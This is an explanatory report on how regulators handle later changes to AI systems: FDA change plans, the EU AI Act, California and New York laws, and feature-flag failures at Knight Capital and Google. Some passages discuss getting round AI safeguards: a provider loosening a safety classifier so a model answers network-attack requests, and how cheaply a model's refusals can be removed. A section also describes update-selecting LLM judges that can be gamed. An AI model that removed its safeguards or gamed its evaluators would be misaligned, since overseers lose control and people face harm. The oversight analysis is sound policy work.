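The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and 28 of them, or 16.7%, had a plan of future changes. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. But radiology had by far the most devices, so only 12% of its devices had a plan, compared with 30% in all other specialties combined. American makers included a plan for 24% of their devices, and foreign makers for 11%.

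All 168 devices were in FDA's middle risk class, so these figures don't cover the highest-risk devices. FDA has authorised plans through all three routes, including premarket approval, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

Almarie and colleagues interpret the low uptake as a sign that makers are unsure how to manage changing models under FDA's expectations. Timing may explain much of the low uptake, because the final guidance appeared on 4 December 2024 and nearly every maker in the study had to prepare its submission using the draft. A count for 2026 would be a much better test of whether makers want these plans.

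The study recorded whether each device had a plan but not which changes the plan covered, so it is hard to know whether makers mainly use plans for routine retraining or for more ambitious changes.

### A change made under a plan

The device maker IMVARIA has published a detailed account of an update to Fibresolve, its software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised the first version in 2024 together with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from IMVARIA, compares that version with a second one made under the plan.

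The original software used only the scan. The update added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses the original model. The new type of neural network and the new inputs make this a fairly large change, which shows that a plan can cover more than routine retraining.

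The plan set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

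The update passed easily, since neither range comes close to −10. However, both ranges include zero, so the study does not show that the new version is better. In this sample, the new version found 37 patients with the disease instead of 34, and wrongly flagged three fewer patients who did not have the disease.

Ten points is a generous margin for software that starts at 41%. Given the uncertainty in this study, a version that found three *fewer* patients with the disease would probably also have passed. The updated device also had to meet the original performance targets, but the sensitivity target was only 30%. This kind of plan protects patients from a large drop in performance, but it lets the maker release an update that makes little difference.

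Another drawback is that the test reused the 300 patients on whom IMVARIA had validated the first version. This allows a direct comparison, and none of the patients had been in the training data, but their records came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. FDA asks makers how they will keep test data representative of current patients and care, and reusing a fixed set of old scans can't do that.

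Still, the study shows the mechanism working as the FDA intended. The maker had committed to a margin, tested the change against the authorised version and kept that version as a fallback.

### What the public can see

Public information about AI devices is limited. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024, and the race or ethnicity of test patients in 26. Approving future changes in advance makes these gaps more serious, because the summary describes the device before the changes, and a doctor who reads it two years later may be reading about a version that nobody uses any more.

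FDA responds that summaries should describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, and that makers should update labels as they release changes. FDA itself sees the complete plan, and the law protects makers' trade secrets. These are fair reasons to keep training methods confidential, but weak reasons to withhold acceptance criteria. IMVARIA, a small company, published its ten-point margin and its results while keeping the full design of its model proprietary, so FDA could reasonably expect every maker to publish the same kinds of information.

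### Monitoring after release

After FDA authorises a plan, it relies heavily on the maker, which tests each change, decides whether it passed and files the evidence in its own records. The maker should summarise its changes when it next applies to FDA, but FDA does not intend to review again whether those made under the plan were adequate.

FDA collects reports of harm in a public database called MAUDE. These reports are poorly suited to diagnostic software, because a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for years and people may not connect it with a software update. The guidance lists questions for the maker to consider, including how it will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events and whether it has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, but it sets no minimum standard for the answers.

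Supporters of the system can point to several safeguards. Section 515C allows FDA to require notification when a device does not work as intended under its plan. *From Bench to Bedside*, a paper on governing health care AI, notes that separate draft guidance from 2025 covers monitoring for *data drift*, in which the data a model receives gradually becomes different from the data its maker used to build it. FDA can also inspect a maker's records, and it must refuse premarket approval if the maker's production controls do not meet the rules.

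Inspections need staff, though. The FDA Group reported in September 2025, citing a ProPublica analysis, that FDA's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the Trump administration, and that the agency's inspection office had lost 16%. Plans help a smaller agency by reducing the number of submissions that reviewers have to read, but they also move more of the important decisions into company files, which FDA needs inspectors to check.

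Some safeguards don't depend on inspectors. If a competitor uses a device with a plan as the predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared, section 515C requires the comparison to use the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a series of changes that FDA had never examined could become the standard for the next device. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

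### Changes nobody can describe yet

One proposal would add plans of future changes to the EU's medical device rules; the EU AI Act already allows something similar. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, and that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply.

It would be hard to let a plan cover unspecified changes without losing what makes it useful. FDA can authorise a change in advance because it knows what the change is and what result would be good enough. If the maker wrote only that it would improve the product, FDA would be approving the maker's judgement. The guidance is somewhat flexible, since more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes.

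Generative AI will be a harder test of these plans, because a model that writes free text can give many acceptable answers and many bad ones to the same question. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported in April 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, none of them generative. The evidence about plans therefore comes from products with much narrower outputs, such as an alarm or a probable diagnosis.

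Developers of generative systems often use a second language model as a judge to grade the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines what happens if the judge also helps choose which update to release. An update might then score well because it suits the judge, without being better for patients. FDA's guidance requires justified reference standards and separate test data, but sets no thresholds for validating such a judge. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, FDA suggested that makers could rerun benchmark tests after a modification, and asked how to evaluate an automated supervisor. It did not specify what evidence a change selected by a judge would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change under the plan, which would bring back some of the delay that plans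 are meant to avoid.

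## AI laws and later changes to a model

The EU AI Act has a provision similar to FDA's plan of future changes. A *provider*, the Act's term for the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, can describe later changes in its first assessment and then make them without a new one. This applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. A separate chapter covers the large models behind chatbots. It involves no certificate, but providers must keep documents current and, for the most capable models, keep assessing risk.

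### High-risk systems and changes foreseen at the start

An AI system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment. The provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

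Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

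Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes in how such a system performs do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The exemption is less useful for dormant functions, because switching one on isn't learning. If a vendor sold a hiring tool with video analysis built in but switched off, and later turned it on, the vendor would have to rely on Article 3(23) and argue that it had foreseen the change in the first assessment.

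The Act does not specify how detailed that foresight must be. The safest reading is that the vendor must have assessed the tool with video analysis switched on, because otherwise a vendor could exempt almost any later change by mentioning it in one sentence of a file. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's analysis that had input from Apple and Microsoft among others, similarly says that changes to learning systems must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It adds that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and that a broader one costs more at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

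CERRE uses a retailer's hiring tool to show that it can be unclear whether a change is a "substantial modification". The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. If the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings menu that the vendor supplied, the code and training data stay the same but the risks may change. CERRE leaves open whether this second change is substantial.

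Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a retailer, becomes its provider and must assess it. The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the original vendor.

Even a properly planned change to one AI system can make another perform worse. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to warn of deterioration on the ward. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's scores. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those its own vendor tested it with, so it may perform worse even though it has not been changed and neither system has had a substantial modification.

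Small updates can also add up, as with the patient monitor whose sensitivity falls a little with each one. CERRE suggests a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one, but warns that this would add to providers' costs.

### Why general-purpose models fall outside these provisions

Both provisions compare a changed system with the version that somebody assessed for a stated purpose. A general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, has no such assessment and no single purpose. A company that builds a CV filter on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and later changes can be compared with that system. But if the chatbot's developer later adds planning and outside tools, an office assistant may start doing parts of a hiring process that nobody assigned to it. CERRE finds the Act poorly suited to this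 case because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything its provider does to develop it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. A provider can therefore retrain a model a year after release without it legally becoming a new model.

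Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties last as long as the model does. The provider must keep the model's technical documentation up to date. If the model poses *systemic risk*, a category for the most advanced models, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

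A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category, but under its guidelines the European Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. This is the right approach to a gated capability because it classifies the model by what it can do with the filter off. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

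### The compute test for other companies

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a change as significant, as an indication, if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

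If the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach these levels. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission likewise expects a modifier to become a provider only in exceptional circumstances.

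The amount of computing used in training is a convenient basis for regulation because a company can calculate it before starting work, but it is a poor guide to whether somebody has activated a dormant capability. The Stanford group that cheaply retrained LLaMA used far less than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Removing a model's trained refusals can also take little computing, and connecting a new tool or finding a better prompt takes no training at all. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification had made a significant difference, but a company that stays far below the threshold has little reason to expect that.

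The Commission set this threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller modifications. It can reasonably do so for a model on its own servers, where it can see what customers do, but this is much harder for downloaded weights.

### What the code of practice asks for

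The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance another way. Signatories first write a general framework for managing risk. Then, before releasing a model, they write a *Model Report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

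The Model Report resembles an application for approval, except that the provider itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. Several of its required contents are relevant to later activation:

- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities
- the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for release would no longer hold
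- a high-level description of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ
- the safety margin, which must allow for later gains in capability and for safeguards that someone circumvents or deactivates

The six-month outlook is the closest thing in the code to the FDA's plan of future changes, but it does not have to include pass marks, and the AI Office does not authorise it.

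Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for release. The examples include further training, new tools and more computing time per answer, which are the main ways a model acquires an added capability. They also include serious incidents and better methods of evaluation, so the measure has some bearing on undetected capabilities too. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before putting the change on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

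Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. It may define them by time, the computing power used in training, the tools available to the model or who has access to it. A provider planning to open a restricted model to more users could make each expansion a trigger point, but the code doesn't require this.

The code handles later changes more directly than the Act does, but it leaves the provider to judge which changes are material. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups object more broadly that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The code does offer one outside check, since providers must generally give independent evaluators free access to the version of a released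 model with the fewest safeguards, which lets them test a gated capability while it is switched on.

### Which duties apply now

The EU amended the Act in 2026 because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July. Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the date for older models comes from the Commission's guidelines.

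| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 to comply |
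| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of purposes, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply. Its rules on substantial modification cover later changes more precisely, but they do not yet bind anyone in practice because the systems they govern have not undergone their first assessments.

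The Commission can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require safeguards or a recall. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

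### American rules on modified models

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, a developer may voluntarily let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order also provides for classified benchmarks of the model's abilities in cyber operations. It does not create a licence, so a developer needs no permission to release or change a model.

The order's 30-day period ends at release, so it is poorly suited to capabilities activated later. If a developer already has a gated capability, government testers could examine it during that period with the safeguards off. To test a tool that the developer connects six months later, the government would need a new offer of access, which it could not require the developer to make.

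California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new *frontier model* or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a model could cross the threshold after its first release.

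SB 53 does not define how much modification is substantial. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification qualifies. They must follow that framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer could therefore bind itself to treat the removal of a safeguard as a substantial modification, but it could also write a definition that covers only new weights.

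New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law. It allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither state has an approval process for models before release or before later changes.

### Loosening a classifier without touching the model

Suppose a provider has released a model with systemic risk and uses a safety classifier to block detailed requests about attacking computer networks. Six months later, the provider raises the score at which the classifier blocks a request, and the model answers many more of these requests. The model's weights do not change. The table applies each rule to this change.

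| Rule | Does the change trigger it? | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|
| EU: substantial modification | No, unless the model is part of a high-risk system | Provider of that system |
| EU: one-third compute test | No, since the original provider made the change and trained nothing | Nobody needs to |
| EU: continuous assessment of systemic risk | Yes, the duty already applies | Provider |
| EU code: update to the Model Report | Yes, if the case for release depended on the stricter classifier | Provider |
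| US executive order | No | Nobody needs to |
| California: new transparency report | Probably not, unless the developer's framework counts safeguards as part of the model | Developer |

If the model were part of a high-risk system, the looser classifier might well count. CERRE lists changes to filters and safety thresholds, along with retraining and new tools, among the modifications that can affect compliance. The list is a proposal for future guidance, but it covers ways a provider can change a system's risk without changing the model.

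The provider has the most room to argue under the code of practice, though its argument would be weak. It could reply that the classifier is separate software, while the code's rule about finishing an assessment before release concerns a deliberate change to *a model*. But under the code's introduction, signatories should consider the system around the model, and the rules on acceptable risk require them to allow for safeguards that stop working. Signatories must also review their whole framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that weaker safeguards have materially undermined it.

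A better argument for the provider would be that the old classifier blocked too many harmless questions and the new setting still stops the dangerous ones. If so, the case for release still holds and the code may not require an immediate update. The provider could be right, since loosening an overcautious filter can be an improvement. But that judgement depends on the provider's own tests, and the AI Office may not learn of the change until the next periodic report.

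California's law could also cover the change through the developer's published framework. If the developer committed to the stricter setting there, loosening the classifier would break that commitment unless the developer revised the framework. If the developer committed only to "appropriate safeguards", it has much more freedom to make the change.

The result would be clearer for a classifier that stops an image generator from undressing real people. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from marketing a system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists content filters among the possible safeguards and makes clear that providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images. Loosening the classifier far enough could therefore make a lawful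 product unlawful.

Even here, the timing leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies, because it covers placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the provider did that before loosening the filter. But under the preamble, providers are expected to correct misuse they observe or that others report, which would make little sense if their duty ended at release.

### Systems used only inside a company

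An AI company's own staff often use a model before the public does, and may do so without the public version's safeguards. They can connect it to internal tools, replace it with a newer version and let it work for longer, all within a week. Such a system has no release date to count back 30 days from, and a report on one version may be out of date before anyone reads it.

The Act applies mainly to models that a provider places on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. CERRE notes that it is not always clear when a process is essential. A customer service may gradually come to depend on a model that sorts documents in a back office, even if the company never supplies the model to customers.

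The Act's preamble excludes some purely internal use from the duties on general-purpose models, but not for models with systemic risk. The duties therefore appear to cover the most capable internal systems. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could describe months of internal use as development, particularly if it used the model mainly to help build the next one.

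The AI Office may still know that the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training ends. Under the code, it must then confirm its general framework for managing risk within four weeks. It doesn't have to submit the detailed Model Report until it is about to put the model on the market. Until then, the office could know how large the model is and how the company manages risk in general, but not what the model can do or which tools employees have given it.

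Tests with outsiders also blur the line between development and release. Developers put unreleased models on public comparison sites, send a random share of users to a new version, or offer private previews to selected customers. The Act's exemption for development excludes "testing in real-world conditions", but its procedure for such tests covers only high-risk systems. CERRE warns that treating every test as a release would heavily burden providers, while a loose reading of the exemption would weaken the Act.

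SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. A fixed schedule suits a continuously changing system better than a trigger, because nobody has to decide which small change was the important one. But three months is a long time for such a system, and the state receives the developer's summary of its own assessment, not access to the model.

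## Feature flags and the failures of dormant code

Most of these rules rely on a company's own records of what it switched on and when. Software companies have been switching on installed code for many years, usually with an on-off setting called a feature flag. Several have had to explain publicly how it went wrong.

### How a flag works

Suppose a company has written a new route planner for its map app. It installs the new planner beside the old one on all its servers, with a few lines of code to choose between them:

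```
function find_route(user, trip):
    share = read_setting("new_planner_share")   # a number from 0 to 100
    if user.id mod 100 < share:
        return new_planner(trip)
    else:
        return old_planner(trip)
```

The program reads the setting every time someone asks for a route. The expression `user.id mod 100` takes the last two digits of the user's account number, so each user has a fixed value from 0 to 99. While the setting is 0, everyone gets the old planner. When staff change it to 1, about 1% of users get the new one. Staff then raise the setting to 10 and later to 100, or put it back to 0 if something goes wrong.

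Installing the new planner changes nothing for users, but changing one number later can change the product for all of them within seconds.

Pete Hodgson, a software consultant, describes four kinds of flag in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017):

| Kind of flag | What it is for | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Holding back a feature that is unfinished or not yet announced | A week or two, sometimes longer |
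| Experiment | Giving groups of users different versions and comparing the results | Hours or weeks |
| Operations | Turning off a feature that is causing trouble or using too much computing power | Mostly short, but a few "kill switches" stay indefinitely |
| Permission | Giving a feature only to certain users, such as staff or paying customers | Often years |

Release flags are the hardest to handle when approval is given at sale, because they may control access to unfinished, untested code that never runs. Permission flags more often control access to finished code, as does the safety classifier that keeps most users from using a gated AI capability.

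A flag can also change type. In one of Hodgson's examples, an online shop puts a panel of recommended products behind a release flag, then an experiment flag, and finally an operations flag. Control passes from developers to product managers to the staff who keep the site running, so the person who could answer a regulator's questions at the start may no longer control the flag.

### Too many combinations to test

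A team that ships code behind a flag has to test it with the flag on and with the flag off, since either setting may be used. With *n* independent flags there are 2ⁿ configurations, so 20 flags make 1,048,576. If one run of the tests takes ten minutes, testing every configuration on one machine would take about 20 years. GitLab, a platform for software developers, had 403 active flags in August 2025 (Tërnava, 2026, *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*), so the number of possible configurations had 122 digits.

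Teams therefore test the combinations they expect to use. Hodgson recommends first testing the current live settings plus any flags the team is about to turn on, then testing again with those flags off in case the team has to roll back the change. Many teams also run some tests with every flag on.

Another method is to test pairs of flags. Twenty flags form 190 pairs with four possible settings each, or 760 cases. A well-chosen set of eight configurations covers all 760, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three flags have particular settings.

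Hodgson defends selective testing on the grounds that most flags don't affect one another. That is plausible for a route planner and a payment page, but it is an assumption about the product that passing the tests does not prove. The count of 2ⁿ combinations also assumes that every server has the same code and that the tests include the kinds of data the code will process in use. The first assumption was false in Knight Capital's failure, and the second was false in Google Cloud's.

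### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out how Knight lost control of its order-sending program in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The failure took nine years to develop:

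- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005:** Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
- **27 July 2012:** Knight began installing code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme, a few servers at a time. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
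- **1 August, from 8:01 am:** An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before trading opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **1 August, 9:30 am:** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

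In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders. It ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million on them.

Knight's attempt to undo the change made matters worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but the old code was still there, so the flag began to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Turning the flag off or disconnecting the program from the market would have been a better response, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

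The case is also relevant to approving a company's procedures, because Knight was already regulated this way. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to maintain controls on their trading systems, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them each year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. In its initial assessment, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal that a control was missing. In later reviews, Knight did not consider whether it needed controls on unused code.

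Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, the certificate covered only whether Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, and the SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that the controls complied. Better wording would not have prevented the failure, but the SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation, or a test of Power Peg in 2005, could have. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

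### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Many companies run their products on computing services rented from Google. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on an outage that began when two-week-old code ran for the first time.

The code belonged to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within the customer's usage limits. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of limit check and installed it one region at a time. Installing code in stages is normally a sensible precaution, but the new check would run only on a certain kind of policy data. No such data existed yet, so Google completed the installation without the faulty part of the code ever running.

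On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control had no error handling for the blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly in every region when it tried to read them. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, users submitted tens of thousands of problem reports about Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

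Google had built an off-switch, which it calls a red button, into the new check. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had turned the check off everywhere within 40 minutes, but this did not immediately restore the service. In one large American region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

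Google concluded that a feature flag would have allowed it to catch the fault in testing, and promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. The conclusion is doubtful, because the check crashed only when it read blank fields. A flag would have let Google enable the check one region at a time, but if Google had turned it on everywhere before 12 June without testing such data, the outage would have been much the same. Google's other promise, to spread new data gradually and verify it along the way, addresses the cause more directly.

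Knight and Google both installed code in stages and then exposed it to live use all at once. A record of careful installation therefore gives an approver only weak evidence that activation will be safe, unless it also shows that the new code ran.

### Flags and off-switches that failed

Flags also bring risks. Three weeks before the June outage, a configuration change at Google turned off a flag by mistake. The flag controlled how one part of the cloud service reported the state of customers' virtual machines to other parts. Google had checks that should have forced a gradual release, but they did not trigger, according to its report *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). The disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

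An off-switch can itself be dormant code that nobody has tested in the situation where staff need it. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, described such a case on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so they followed the written procedure and turned the tool off with a kill switch. They had used the switch successfully before, but never on this type of rule, and this use exposed a programming error that had gone undetected for years. The resulting failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

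### How long flags stay in the code

Tërnava traced the flags in two large open-source products, GitLab and Kubernetes, through their version histories up to August 2025. Kubernetes manages programs running across many servers.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 (74%) | 3,038 (88%) |
| Median life, allowing for flags still in use | 734 days | 185 days |
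| Active flags older than any flag yet removed | 8 | 25 |

The difference in median life is smaller than it looks, because a typical flag lasts about six releases in both projects. Kubernetes releases a new version about every three months and GitLab every month. The 74% for Kubernetes is probably too high, because in April 2022 its developers alphabetized the list of flags and removed several old ones, which the study counted as 112 additions and 123 removals.

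Both products have rules that call for removing flags, so they probably have fewer leftover flags than many others. Even so, one Kubernetes flag had been at the experimental stage since 2019. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) describes an earlier study of 12 projects and 61 practitioners that also found some long-lived flags had outlasted their intended purpose.

The delivery company DoorDash has far more flags. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports over 56,000, with about 2,300 new ones each month. DoorDash calls a flag *stale* if the code still refers to it and nobody has modified it for 90 days, unless staff have retired or exempted it. In May 2026, only 1,659 flags (about 3%) were stale, but removing one by hand takes an engineer an estimated one to two hours.

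DoorDash now uses AI agents for this work. In an evaluation of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 as they were and 14 after minor revisions, and had to make significant corrections to the other five. Each removal cost $4.79 on average, so clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000 in model charges, plus the engineers' time for review. That makes it harder for a company to justify keeping unneeded code because of the cost of removing it.

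There is much less evidence about how often flags cause errors. Tërnava cites research linking flag adoption with defect rates, but a correlation cannot show that flags cause defects, since teams may change other working methods when they adopt flags. Public incident reports don't settle the question either, because companies usually publish them after large failures, and nobody counts the times a flag let staff turn off a bad feature before customers noticed.

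### Deactivated code in aircraft

Aviation treats dormant code much more strictly. DO-178C, a 2011 standard for developing airborne software, has a section on *deactivated code*, which the developer deliberately includes but does not intend to run in a given aircraft. Such code might control an optional instrument that only some airlines bought.

*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard, explains that the developer must trace dormant code to a written requirement, identify it in the plans from the start, and design a mechanism that prevents accidental activation. The developer must also treat it as carefully as the rest of the software during development, although the standard may allow less rigour for code that should never run in any configuration.

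The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, already called for a description of how the developer would keep deactivated code from being enabled, according to a slide in Johnson's *Software Development*. The newer version addresses the issue earlier, during planning and design, so that the developer doesn't first discover unused code when checking which parts the tests have exercised.

Power Peg would have failed these requirements. Knight no longer needed it, and only a flag kept it off, which Knight then reused for another function. Under DO-178C, Knight would have had to remove the code, or justify keeping it and show how it would stay off.

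The standard also requires a developer who cites a product's safe service record as evidence to consider whether part of the code was inactive during that time. This is a good rule for any product with dormant functions, because a million trouble-free hours with a function off provide almost no evidence of how the function behaves when it is on.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way, though not a compulsory one, of showing that software meets the rules. A company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

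The whole approach would be hard to apply to a company that adds 2,300 flags a month, and harder still to a language model, since nobody can trace an ability in the weights to a written requirement. It suits the ordinary software around the model better. A developer could be expected to list every tool the model has but cannot yet use, explain why each one is there, and demonstrate what keeps it off.

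### Records an inspector could check

The most basic record is a log of who changed each flag, when, and for which users. Hodgson prefers to keep settings in the same version-controlled files as the code where possible, because setting changes then go through the same tests as code changes and leave a history. Operations flags often have to change faster than this process allows, so they need a separate log. The UN vehicle rule already requires a comparable record for updates that change a car's configuration.

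An inspector would also need to see the live settings. At DoorDash, the default value in the code can differ from the value in use, so someone reading only the code could be wrong about which features were on. The log should also cover data that can activate code, since Google's June outage began with a new policy rather than a flag change.

For staged exposure, an inspector could ask for the date and size of each stage, the results that would have stopped the release, and the number of times the new code ran. The inspector could use that last number to work out which faults a stage was likely to reveal. Suppose a product has a million users, each user tries the feature once, and a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses. A 1% stage has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and a 10% stage has about a 63% chance.

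What the company measures matters as much as the number of users. In Hodgson's example of a 1% release, the company measures user engagement and revenue, which might look healthy while a feature was doing harm. Crashes are easy to count automatically, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice doesn't produce an error message.

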